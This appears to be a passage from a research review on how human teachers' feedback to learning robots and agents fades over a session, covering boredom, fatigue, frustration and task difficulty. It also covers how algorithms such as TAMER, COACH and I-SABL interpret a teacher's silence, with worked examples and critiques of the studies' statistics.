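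The instructions left people little room to reduce their feedback over time. Participants were asked to press a key "if it has made a [good/bad] move", and almost any Tetris placement is one or the other, so someone following the instructions conscientiously would respond to nearly every piece, however well the learner was playing. Feedback rates were indeed high. For their next experiment, in which the learner played worse when feedback dropped, Knox and colleagues told people to press a key "if you feel it is necessary" to reward or punish it. They wanted to lower the usual rate and leave people freer to choose their own, so that differences between groups would be easier to see.

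The group with an ordinary learner responded less often than the teachers in the critique experiment, although the learning program was the same and both groups knew they were teaching. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two wordings, and the instructions differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the phrase. But it suggests that feedback rates depend partly on what people think they have been asked to do. A person told to mark every move will keep marking good ones long after the learner has mastered them, while a person told to respond when necessary could reasonably stop when the learner improves. Feedback curves from different experiments therefore can't be compared without checking the instructions.

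### Teachers see behaviour, not learning

To give feedback that matches the advantage exactly, a teacher would have to read the learner's policy directly. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that, in practice, teachers estimate the policy from the learner's behavior. So if teachers give less feedback because the learner has improved, they do so because its behavior appears to have improved.

People are good at judging how well a learner is doing now. In the first of the improving-dog experiments, participants rated the dog's ability after each game day, and their ratings rose and fell almost exactly with its scripted skill (an average correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They were much worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before, with a correlation of 0.44 in the 2019 article, although the 2015 report had given 0.85 for the same 37 people. Participants were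 also wrong about why the dog improved, since everyone rated it as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback, which had no effect on it.

A robot's skill affects more than the number of mistakes there are to correct. In their experiment on correcting a robot arm, Wang and colleagues varied the arm's competence and its legibility, meaning how easily people could tell where it was heading. For each person, the arm either took the most direct path, exaggerated its movement to reveal its target early, or first moved towards holes it was not aiming for. There were two levels of competence, and ten people saw each of the six combinations of competence and motion.

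The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot, and so to step in later and overlook more of its failures. The opposite happened:

| | Poor robot (due to succeed 25% of the time) | Good robot (due to succeed 75% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of the path left when people stepped in, with exaggerated motion | 4% | 16% |
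| Share of the path left when people stepped in, with direct motion | 5% | 14% |

From the first two rows, people corrected roughly 67% of the poor robot's attempts and 32% of the good robot's. The better robot got less feedback overall, which fits the improvement explanation, but only because it failed less often. On comparable attempts, people were stricter with the good robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of it and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, while they gave the poor robot the benefit of the doubt. The dog owners were similarly lenient towards a learner that had been doing badly. The kind of motion made no significant difference to how accurately people predicted success or failure.

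The figure for unnecessary corrections is the least certain of these. It varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so a few very active participants could account for much of it. Each person saw only one level of competence, so the experiment shows how people treat a robot that is good from the start. People who have watched a robot improve may treat it differently.

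If teachers' standards rise as a learner improves, feedback will fall more slowly, because teachers will start to notice faults they used to let pass. Ji and Chen looked for rising standards in the recordings from the 50 people in GUIDE. In their example, an evaluator might at first reward an agent for exploring as it searches for an object, then mark it down for the same wandering once it should be heading for the target. They used an image-recognition network to place short clips of the agent's behaviour on a map, with similar clips close together, and coloured each clip by its score. Neighbouring clips often had very different scores, especially in the two tasks that involved exploring. Ji and Chen take this as a sign of changing expectations. However, the map doesn't show when people gave each score, so someone who scored carelessly throughout would produce a similar picture.

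A teacher can also think a robot is learning when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, August 2026) proposes a scale for how closely a robot's learning is tied to the teaching. From lowest to highest, the levels are a robot that doesn't learn from the session, one that updates once after the teacher has finished, one that updates at intervals during the session, and one that learns continuously. Dallas, Dallas and Louie selected 20 of the 195 papers in the reference list of an existing article on robots that learn from people. They placed each paper on the scale twice, once for how the robot actually learned and once for how its learning would have appeared to the teacher.

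The robot's actual progress often differed from what the teacher believed. In several of the studies the robot learned nothing, but scripted movements or a shifting gaze made it seem to be learning. Teachers responded by changing their timing and exaggerating their demonstrations, which did not help the robot learn. A robot may also update after every step while its teacher notices nothing until its behaviour changes a lot. Dallas and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and it rests on their own reading of 20 varied studies, many of them about demonstrations rather than praise or correction. It does not show how often teachers misjudge a robot's progress, or whether they give less feedback when they do.

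A teacher who misses a robot's progress may give up on it or repeat a lesson it has already learned, while one who sees progress that isn't real may stop too soon. Explaining how the robot learns would help, since people find this hard to work out for themselves. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it sets of coloured shapes. When asked whether they knew which sets the robot learned from, they gave average ratings between 2.1 and 2.5 out of 5. The researchers deliberately made the rules hard to guess, so people may do better with a simpler robot.

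People can miss the second error even when they watch the robot perform. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 people to correct an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the software replaced the agent's policy with whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the person's corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

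People's accuracy depended on which grid they watched. One group saw both versions on the grid they had just been correcting. When an update had made the agent worse on average across 18 grids, they picked the better version only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Another group saw both versions on the grid where the versions' scores differed most, and picked the better one 72.7% of the time. Solomon and colleagues attribute many of the errors to people's habit of assuming that feedback helps.

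They did not measure whether people gave less feedback after a change that looked like an improvement. But someone training a robot at home will usually judge it in the place where they have just corrected it, which is where a bad update is easiest to mistake for a good one. If people do give less feedback when the robot seems to have improved, some will stop while it still makes mistakes in other rooms.

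## Do people give less feedback because they are bored or tired, or because the task is hard?

A teacher may also stop responding for reasons that have little to do with how well the robot is doing. Pressing the same two keys for a quarter of an hour is dull, watching closely takes effort, and correcting a robot that doesn't seem to respond is annoying. The teacher may also be trying to do something else at the same time. "Fatigue" doesn't describe all of these causes, and they need different remedies. A new game might help with boredom but not exhaustion, and a rest won't help with annoyance.

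The four causes should look different in the data:

| Cause | After a rest | When something new happens | When teachers quit | Accuracy of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Little lasting change | Feedback recovers | Once the novelty has gone | Falls when attention wanders |
| Tiredness | Feedback recovers | Little change | Late | Falls, and responses get slower |
| Frustration | Little change | Feedback recovers only if the learner starts to respond | Early, and mostly with unresponsive learners | May stay high |
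| Divided attention | Little change | Feedback recovers when the other task eases | At no particular time | Falls at busy moments |

These predictions come from the ordinary meanings of the words, and real teachers will often be bored and tired at once. Still, the predictions help interpret experiments where feedback dropped and the researchers had to guess why.

### Watching for rare mistakes

A teacher who steps in only when something goes wrong has to keep watching for occasional problems, a kind of task psychologists have studied since the 1940s. In one experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small, regular jumps and report the occasional double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour than during it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. They still disagree about whether it happens because constant watching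 is hard work and tires people, or because so little happens that people get bored and their minds drift.

In a study by Wang and colleagues, people correcting a robot arm missed fewer failures, rather than more, as the session went on. One likely reason is that failures weren't rare, since even the good robot was due to fail a quarter of the time. The work also changed a little, because the arm moved on to a new shape after every 16 attempts.

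As a robot improves, teaching it becomes more like watching Mackworth's dial. If the robot fails every other time at first but only once in a hundred times later, the teacher has less to react to and may stop watching closely just as the mistakes become hard to catch. The robot's progress would then cause the teacher's boredom, so the two would not be rival explanations for falling feedback. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't test this because failures were common throughout.

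### Two jobs at once

The clearest evidence on divided attention comes from an experiment in which people controlled a robot while giving it feedback. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017), 13 people trained a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot. Its right arm bent and straightened in a fixed pattern, and its left elbow had to learn to match.

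Each person did three runs, in random order. In one, they wore an armband that measured muscle activity in their forearm, and flexed and relaxed their wrist in time with the robot's right arm. The learner used this signal to decide how to move the robot's left elbow. In another, the computer supplied the muscle signal and the person only gave feedback, by pressing keys to reward or punish the robot. In the third, they did both, wearing the armband on their right arm and pressing keys with their left hand.

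People gave noticeably less feedback when the robot's right arm began to move and they had to change what their wrist was doing. Feedback picked up again after about 50 time steps, or a second and a half. We would expect this pattern if the other task briefly divided their attention.

The evidence that people gave less feedback overall is weaker. Mathewson and Pilarski say their results suggest this, but the difference in total counts between the two feedback runs was not significant. Some people gave feedback more than 400 times in a run and others gave much less. With that much variation, an experiment with 13 people could easily have missed a real difference.

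Mathewson and Pilarski only suggest that fatigue might change how much feedback people give and how often it is correct, and that limiting feedback might spare teachers some effort. Their data are unlikely to show a decline in feedback, partly because each run lasted just over five minutes (10,400 time steps of 30 milliseconds). Their plot of feedback timing also overlays the 13 repetitions of the movement, so a teacher who stopped responding after three minutes would be hard to pick out.

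### Judging or advising

Judging each action may be more boring than telling the learner what to do. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, using the Mountain Car task, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb a hill.

Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning took part. Ten judged the car's last action, pressing one key to agree and another to disagree. The other ten advised the car, pressing a key to make it accelerate left or right on the next step. Students had half a second to respond at each step, but they could lengthen or shorten that time, and they could always do nothing. The researchers explained the correct strategy to everyone beforehand. Each session lasted until the student thought the car had learned the task or got tired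 of helping.

The advisers did more, and did it better:

| Measure | Advisers compared with judges | p |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps with a response | More than twice as many | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with a response | Almost twice as high | 0.11 |
| Share of responses that were correct | About twice as high | Below 0.001 |

The result for accuracy is very strong, but the result for feedback rate (the share of steps with feedback) is not. Bignold and colleagues treated any p-value up to 0.1146 as significant because they had so few participants. One of their results, on how well students thought the car followed their advice, has exactly that p-value, so they seem to have chosen the threshold after seeing the data. The difference in feedback rate isn't significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, so it could be due to chance.

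They also conclude that advisers were willing to help for longer, but their evidence is the number of steps on which people responded, not the length of the session. The average over all 20 students was only 9.15 steps with a response, which works out at roughly six or fewer for each judge and 12 or more for each adviser. Six key presses are also too few to show whether someone's feedback was fading.

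Bignold and colleagues argue that reaction time explains the judges' low accuracy better than inattention does. If a student presses a key slightly late, the program applies the response to the next step. Late advice is usually still right, because the car should keep accelerating the same way for many steps. But a late judgement is often wrong, because an untrained car acts almost at random and may have just done something different. The pattern of mistakes supports this explanation, since the advisers' errors were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the correct action changes, while the judges' were scattered everywhere. So a drop in accuracy isn't good evidence of tiredness unless the researcher has allowed for reaction time.

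In the same study, students responded most often in situations that the car reaches only after it has learned to build up speed, and these tended to be the last situations they responded to before ending the session. This suggests that many kept going while the car improved and then quit, rather than slowly losing interest. But good driving may be easier to judge, and Bignold and colleagues did not report how many students stopped because they were satisfied and how many because they were tired.

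The experiment also doesn't show that advising is less boring than judging. The car went left when an adviser pressed "left", but when a judge pressed "disagree", the program subtracted one from a reward, and the researchers had deliberately made the car learn slowly. Advisers could see that every key press worked, which may have mattered more than the kind of feedback they gave.

### Learners that ignore their teachers

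Teachers may become frustrated when their advice has no visible effect. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) describes a learner designed to avoid this. If the teacher says "go right", the learner goes right at once and keeps going for a set time. Krening suggests two to eight seconds as a starting point. The learner also follows the advice whenever it is in the same situation again, unless the teacher has since given different advice.

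Krening had people train a learner that took advice and one that learned from spoken praise and criticism. Both had to rescue an injured person in a Minecraft game while avoiding radiation. People found the learner that took advice less frustrating and more intelligent, and could see more clearly how it used what they told it. It also needed less instruction. Less feedback can be a sign of good design, because one instruction that lasts five seconds replaces many separate key presses.

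Krening argues that frustrated people are unlikely to carry on or come back for another session. This is plausible, but Krening offers it as a reason to measure frustration, not as a finding. A later experiment suggests that frustrated teachers may keep giving plenty of feedback, at least for a while.

In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (2021), Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues asked each participant to train four learners to find a character in a Minecraft maze. People used the arrow keys to tell the learner where to go. One learner took a single step in that direction and another took five. A third waited two seconds before taking its step, and the last obeyed only 60% of the time. The researchers varied the order of the learners between participants. They ran the experiment with 24 people, and then with another 30 in a maze with water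 that the learner had to avoid.

People rated the unreliable learner worst on almost everything, including frustration. When asked what affected their frustration, 67% of participants in the first experiment and 50% in the second mentioned whether the learner did what they told it to do.

In the first experiment, people gave less advice to the learners they trained later in the session (p = 0.003). Srivastava and colleagues conclude that people had become tired or disengaged. But the unreliable learner got as much advice late in the session as early on. If people had been too tired to press the arrow keys, they should have pressed them less for that learner too. They evidently had the energy to give more advice when they thought the learner needed it.

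Practice could explain the decline better than tiredness. By the time people trained their third learner, they presumably knew the maze and wasted fewer key presses. The unreliable learner would still have needed repeated instructions, however well people knew the route. The effect of order was also weaker in the second experiment (p = 0.08), even though avoiding the water made the task more demanding.

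The unreliable learner therefore got a lot of feedback because it was frustrating to train. An engineer who only counted key presses might conclude it was the most engaging of the four. Participants could stop training any learner that frustrated them too much, but Srivastava and colleagues report averages per attempt at the maze, which don't show who gave up early.

### Robots that keep getting things wrong

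People sometimes stay with a failing robot even when they could walk away. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues describe a robot arm that made coffee in a university hallway for about three weeks. They programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as not putting a cup under the machine, and it also made unplanned ones. The researchers filmed 39 visits by 49 people, some of whom came in groups or more than once.

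People reacted to 42 of the 43 mistakes. They smiled, talked about what had gone wrong, leaned in for a better look or tried to help. The robot made more than one mistake in 13 of the visits. During six of these (46%), people disengaged by looking at their phones, reading the consent form or walking away. During nine (69%), someone stepped in to help, for example by fetching a cup. People did both in at least two visits.

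These percentages are too uncertain to generalize from, since one more visit would shift either figure by several points. It's also unclear how much of the disengagement was due to the mistakes. Apart from their reactions to errors, people used their phones in 38% of the 39 visits, and waiting five minutes for coffee is boring even when the robot works. The robot also wasn't learning from anyone, so the study shows how bystanders react to a faulty robot, not how people treat a robot that is struggling to learn from them.

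The repeat visits fit the predictions for boredom better. Of the seven people who came back at least once, five stopped filming the robot and three paid it less attention, which suggests that the novelty was wearing off. But three of the seven reacted when the robot succeeded at something it had previously got wrong, and one said "oh it worked this time". An unexpected success, like a mistake, can apparently revive someone's interest.

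People can also keep teaching a robot that cannot learn the task. In an experiment from *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), people taught a robot rules by giving it examples. In one condition, the robot lacked a feature that it needed to learn one of the rules. People gave this robot significantly more examples if they could see what it had understood than if they could not. They kept trying to teach the impossible rule until they realised that the robot would never learn it.

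A robot's mistakes also change the kind of feedback people give. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed 62 people six videos of a robot arm making a salad, each about 20 seconds long. In two of them, the robot added the right ingredient. In the other four, it missed a cup, poured from an empty one, spilled onions on the table or added dishwasher pods to the bowl.

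For each video, 32 of the participants chose between rating the robot as good or bad and telling it how to move. They tended to rate the successes and give instructions after the mistakes. They also spent longer on the mistakes (p < 0.001) and applied their feedback to a shorter part of the video. The other 30 participants, who could type whatever they liked, wrote more about the mistakes but did not spend significantly longer on them (p = 0.67).

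The worst mistake, adding dishwasher pods, was a partial exception: more people simply rated the robot as bad for it than for any other mistake. One participant explained that the robot's movements were fine but it was missing a concept, which is hard to teach by telling an arm to move left or right. If the available buttons don't fit the problem, a teacher may just press the simplest one, and a researcher might mistake that for a lack of effort.

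We can't tell from Huang and colleagues' study whether mistakes make people give feedback more often. Participants had to give one to five pieces of feedback per video, but the analysis covers time, length and detail, not the number of pieces. Participants also had little time to get bored, because the session had only six short videos and lasted about 15 minutes.

### Hard tasks

A task can be hard for the learner, hard for the teacher to do, or hard for the teacher to judge. The last should affect feedback most, because a teacher who can't tell whether a move was good has a reason to stay silent.

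In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the second kind of difficulty. They had 36 people play eight rounds of Set, a card game in which players look for three cards that together satisfy certain rules. After each round, each person rated how hard it had been, then watched a robot try to solve the same round and scored each of its attempts from 1 to 10.

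People failed to find the answer within a minute in 173 of the 288 rounds. The correlation between a round's difficulty rating and the score they gave the robot was 0.01, which means almost no relationship. This fits the idea behind training with feedback, that people can judge a performance they couldn't manage themselves. But the screen showed them the correct answer before the robot began, which made judging much easier than playing. They also had to score every attempt, so the experiment can't show whether people respond less often when a task is hard.

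The maze experiments by Srivastava and colleagues come closer to answering this, because people could choose how much advice to give. People gave more advice and were more frustrated when the maze had water in it, so the harder task went with more feedback. However, the two versions of the maze had different participants. The water also gave people more to warn the learner about, and it made the task more dangerous for the learner without making it much harder for the teacher to see what was wrong.

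Over a few minutes, teachers tend to put in more effort in response to mistakes and hazards, so the evidence doesn't support a simple rule that people give up when things get difficult. We don't yet know what happens over an hour, or when the teacher can't tell good moves from bad ones.

### Telling boredom from satisfaction

None of the studies in which feedback fell measured boredom directly. Srivastava and colleagues asked people how frustrated they were, but not how bored or tired, and then inferred tiredness or disengagement from the drop in advice. Mathewson and Pilarski and MacGlashan and colleagues mentioned fatigue but didn't measure it. The reasoning easily becomes circular when boredom is inferred from the drop in feedback and then used to explain it.

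Facial expressions are a more independent sign of interest. In *REACT* (2024), Candon, Georgiou and colleagues analysed video of 72 people who played six games of Space Invaders with a Nao robot as their teammate. In some games, the robot came over to the player's side of the screen to help. People's faces moved more the first time this happened than the sixth time, which came one game later. In a second experiment, a robot photographer took pictures of 40 people, whose expressions became slightly weaker over the session. But their expressions grew stronger in the build-up to each photograph, so people were not simply losing energy.

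People can keep teaching a robot even when their faces are still. Candon and colleagues did not report whether players pressed fewer feedback keys as their expressions faded. Players gave the robot feedback by keyboard throughout, and the published data include every key press, so another researcher could check whether key presses and facial expressions declined together. That analysis would need to account for the robot changing its strategy after every second game.

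A new experiment could separate boredom from satisfaction more clearly. Participants would watch a learner for half an hour and be told to respond only when they thought it necessary. The learner would start badly and become good for one group, be good from the start for another, and stay bad for a third. The researchers would script its behaviour, as Ho and colleagues did with their virtual dog, so that a teacher's feedback could not affect how well it played.

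If people give less feedback because they are satisfied, feedback should fall sharply in the group whose learner improves and hardly at all in the group whose learner stays bad. If they are bored or tired, feedback should fall in all three groups. The group whose learner is good from the start would help to separate the effect of progress from the effect of time, because its teachers would have reason to be satisfied but would see no progress.

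After 20 minutes, a third of each group would take a short rest, a third would carry on with new scenery, and a third would carry on as before. Tired teachers should recover after the rest, and bored teachers should recover when the scenery changes. The researchers would also ask everyone how bored, tired and satisfied they were, but only once, because asking repeatedly could itself become tedious.

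However, the new scenery may also prompt a satisfied teacher to respond again, to check that the learner can still do the task, and this would look just like a bored teacher regaining interest. To tell them apart, the researchers could have the learner make a few obvious mistakes shortly before the scenery changes. A satisfied teacher who has stopped giving feedback but is still watching should correct them at once, while a bored or tired one should miss some or respond late. The researchers could use only a few mistakes, because each one would also give a bored teacher something new to look at.

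## What does the learner make of a teacher's silence?

Late in a session, a teacher may not respond to most of the learner's actions, so the programmer has to decide how the learning program should handle silence. The program can ignore it, as TAMER does by skipping the update whenever the teacher presses no key. It can count silence as mild approval, since a teacher who saw a mistake would probably have objected. Or it can allow for the teacher being absent, which would make the silence unrelated to the action.

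How a program should interpret silence depends on why the teacher has gone quiet. A program that ignores silence misses most of the approval it could have learned from when the teacher is satisfied. But if the teacher has left the room, a program that counts silence as approval will keep reinforcing whatever the robot is doing, including its mistakes.

Some programs treat silence as a reward of zero, which can count against an action the teacher has praised. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) built such a learner, modelled on Cobot, that averages the rewards for each action. Suppose a teacher praises an action ten times, at +1 each, then watches it 30 more times in contented silence. The average falls from 1 to 0.25. Giving silence a small positive value doesn't solve the problem, because at +0.5 the average still falls to about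 0.63. Loftin and colleagues point out that such a learner could eventually abandon a correct action because its teacher had stopped praising it.

### Silence as evidence

Loftin and colleagues treat each response, or lack of one, as evidence about which action the teacher wants. In their model, the teacher first judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability e. The teacher then withholds praise with probability m⁺ if the action seemed correct, or correction with probability m⁻ if it seemed wrong.

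Silence can follow a correct action in two ways. The teacher may recognise it as correct and withhold praise, or mistake it for an error and withhold correction. The same reasoning applies to a wrong action, which gives:

P(silence | correct) = (1 − e)m⁺ + e m⁻

P(silence | wrong) = (1 − e)m⁻ + e m⁺

A teacher who seldom praises but usually corrects might have m⁺ = 0.7, m⁻ = 0.1 and e = 0.1. The probability of silence is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64 after a correct action, and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16 after a wrong one. Silence is therefore evidence that the action was correct, with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1.

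Now suppose the same teacher watches only half the time. Every unwatched step is silent, so the probabilities become 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.82 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58. Silence still favours "correct", but only by about 1.4 to 1. Other teachers' silence can mean the opposite, or nothing at all (e is 0.1 throughout):

| Teacher | m⁺ | m⁻ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after a wrong action | What silence favours |
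|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly corrects | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | Correct, 4 to 1 |
| Mostly corrects, watches half the time | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.58 | Correct, 1.4 to 1 |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | Wrong, 4.6 to 1 |
| Responds equally often to both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |

Suppose a learner has four possible actions and starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right. After one silence from the attentive teacher who mostly corrects, the probability that its action was correct rises from 25% to 57%. After one silence from the teacher who watches half the time, the probability rises only to 32%, and reaching 57% takes four silences.

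Fading feedback can mislead the learner because the meaning of a teacher's silence can change during a session. A teacher might start by praising good moves and ignoring bad ones, then stop praising once the learner knows the task. Silence then means "fine" instead of "wrong". With e = 0.1, one piece of praise favours "correct" by 9 to 1. But if the learner still takes silence to mean "wrong", two silences count against the action by about 21 to 1, which more than cancels the praise. The learner would then start to doubt what it had learned, even though the teacher was happy with its performance.

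### What a wrong guess costs

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, measured the cost of misreading silence with simulated teachers. The learner moved around a grid and had to work out which of 192 tasks the teacher had in mind. Each task combined one of 48 goal squares with a rule about which obstacles to avoid. These are the average numbers of steps before the learner identified the right task:

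| Simulated teacher | Learner ignores silence | Learner takes silence as "wrong" | Learner takes silence as "correct" | Learner works out the teacher's habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to nearly everything | 47 | 67 | 66 | 44 |
| Mostly praises | 153 | 65 | Usually failed | 69 |
| Mostly corrects | 191 | Usually failed | 51 | 76 |

Ignoring silence was slow but safer than misreading it, which usually kept the learner from ever finding the right task. The teacher who mostly corrects is the closest to a real teacher whose feedback has thinned out, because there is less to correct as the learner improves. A learner that took this teacher's silence as "correct" needed 11 explicit responses, compared with 37 for one that ignored silence.

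These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulated teachers followed the same model that the learner used to interpret them, and they never left or changed their habits.

### What people mean by silence

Loftin and colleagues also tested the idea on people, who trained an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The teacher could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and pressed a button when training was complete.

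One program, SABL, ignored silence because it assumed that the teacher was equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong moves. Another, I-SABL, estimated each teacher's habits during training. Once explicit feedback had established the right direction for some rats, I-SABL could check how often the teacher had stayed silent after right and wrong moves towards those rats, and use this to interpret silence after the dog's moves towards other rats.

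I-SABL learned the right response to all 12 rats in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL (p < 0.01). This is the best evidence from people that interpreting silence helps. An earlier study with the same task found a larger gap, with SABL succeeding in 53% of sessions and two learners that averaged rewards succeeding in 17% and 19%. But SABL ignored silence there too, so interpreting silence can't explain that gap. One of the two weaker learners skipped silent steps and the other counted them as zero, which made almost no difference in such short sessions.

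The comparison with I-SABL leaves out many of the people whose silence would be hardest to interpret. Of the 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one dog, and the researchers used only sessions that the teacher had marked as complete, so someone who lost interest and walked away would not have been counted.

*Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014) sorted 227 sessions from these two studies by whether the teacher had responded to more than half of the dog's correct moves, and to more than half of its wrong ones. In 125 sessions, teachers usually rewarded correct moves but stayed silent after wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, and in three they usually responded to neither. In the other six, they usually corrected mistakes but stayed silent after correct moves. So in over half the sessions, silence was closer to disapproval than approval,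 and teachers like the correcting one in the worked example were rare.

Many of these volunteers came from dog-training groups, where trainers often reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour. When the researchers repeated the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, teachers usually responded to both good and bad moves in 86% of 519 sessions, and mostly rewarded in 11%. The workers earned a bonus if the learner got at least 90% of its responses right, which gave them a reason to respond to every move. Changing the dog to a robot made no significant difference. Teachers who mostly corrected were again rare, at less than 1%.

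Few teachers changed their habits during a session. The 2015 article compares the first and second halves of the volunteers' sessions, and teachers went from usually praising correct moves to usually not praising them in only five of the 227. This seems to conflict with the steep falls in feedback in Tetris and Infinite Mario, but the average session lasted less than four minutes, and teachers could stop as soon as they were satisfied, so they had little reason to stay and say nothing. The comparison would also miss a teacher who went from praising 90% of correct moves to praising 60%, because both count as usually praising.

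### Telling teachers what silence will mean

A designer could also tell teachers how the learner will interpret silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). They asked 26 volunteers to watch five-minute videos of Pac-Man, a game in which a character eats pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. After each move the volunteers could press one button for a correct action, another for a bad one, or do nothing. They did nothing 30% of the time.

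The learner used policy shaping, a method that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013). It treats each piece of feedback as evidence that an action is good or bad, and combines this evidence with what the learner learns from the game's score. Cederborg and colleagues assumed that people judge correctly 70% of the time. One press of the "correct" button therefore puts the probability that an action is good at 70%, and a second press raises it to 84%.

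Everyone first rated two videos without being told what silence would mean. Half then heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it could have done better. They rated the same videos again in mirror image, so that they wouldn't recognise them. The researchers then used each set of ratings to train new learners for 1,000 games:

| Ratings used in training | Average score, first maze | Average score, second maze |
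|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| People not told what silence means | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

In a study by Cederborg and colleagues, telling people that silence would count as approval made their feedback less useful. One possible reason is that they used the "correct" button less, because the instructions reserved it for moves they were sure were best. But the two groups had only 13 people each, and the reported margins of error are too narrow because they treat 30 training runs with the same person's ratings as 30 separate samples.

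The researchers also varied how the learner interpreted silence. Counting it as "good" worked better than counting it as "bad", even with ratings from people who had been told that silence would mean "bad". Cederborg and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean people naturally use silence as approval, because the videos showed fairly good play and a learner could benefit from copying almost anything in them. When the researchers labelled every move "good", whatever people had said, the learner did significantly better than when they labelled every move "bad".

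This result may still be useful for a robot that has already learned most of its task. If the robot is right nine times out of ten, most silences will follow correct actions, whatever the teacher means by them. But silence will also count as approval of the robot's remaining mistakes, which it most needs to unlearn.

### When weak praise is worse than silence

MacGlashan and colleagues took a different approach in the article that reported their dog experiment. Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), assumes that feedback compares an action with the learner's usual behaviour. Silence then means "about the same as usual", and the learner has no reason to change. The basic update is

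θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is a small step size and f is the feedback. π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence (f = 0) leaves the policy unchanged.

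Suppose a learner starts out choosing between two actions with equal probability. With a step size of 1 and a policy that has one adjustable score per action, one press of +1 raises the probability of the praised action from 50% to 73%, and a second press raises it to 82%. If the teacher then gives no feedback for an hour, the probability stays at 82%.

Like COACH, TAMER doesn't change its policy during silence. But in TAMER, praise weaker than the learner predicted counts against the action, whereas in COACH any praise strengthens it.

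MacGlashan and colleagues showed the difference on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. Using TAMER, they gave it many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they put both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once, and it drove forward.

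Suppose, with invented numbers, that a TAMER robot predicts feedback of 4 for staying still and 3 for driving forward when both objects are in view. The teacher rewards it once for staying, so the error is 1 − 4 = −3. If the program corrects half of the error, the prediction for staying falls to 2.5, and driving forward becomes the greedy action. Without any feedback, the robot would have stayed still. A teacher whose praise fades from several presses to one can therefore do more harm to a TAMER robot's training than a teacher who stops responding.

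The researchers also trained the TurtleBot to do five tasks, such as following the ball or going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The teacher had buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, far too often for anyone to rate each one, so COACH spreads the credit from each press over earlier actions, with less for older ones. Credit from the +1 and −1 buttons halved about every half second into the past. Credit from the +4 button took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reward a long stretch of behaviour during which the teacher had been silent.

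With COACH, the robot learned all five tasks in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler tasks but tended to forget earlier lessons as it learned new ones, and it failed at the two tasks that combined several skills.

The teacher, however, was one of the co-authors and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, which is the kind of feedback COACH was designed for. The researchers describe the results as qualitative and don't compare success rates over repeated trials. They also designed the unlearning case to expose a weakness in TAMER. The test shows that COACH can work on a real robot with a teacher who understands it, but not how well it would work with one who stops responding out of boredom. Because silence doesn't change the robot's behavior, that teacher's robot would keep its bad habits along with its good ones.

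### Is anyone watching?

None of these methods checks whether the teacher is paying attention. Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, designed a robot that behaves differently when someone is watching. Their example is a household robot that puts away dishes. If it tries new ways of handling cups while nobody is there to stop it, it may break them and leave glass around the kitchen.

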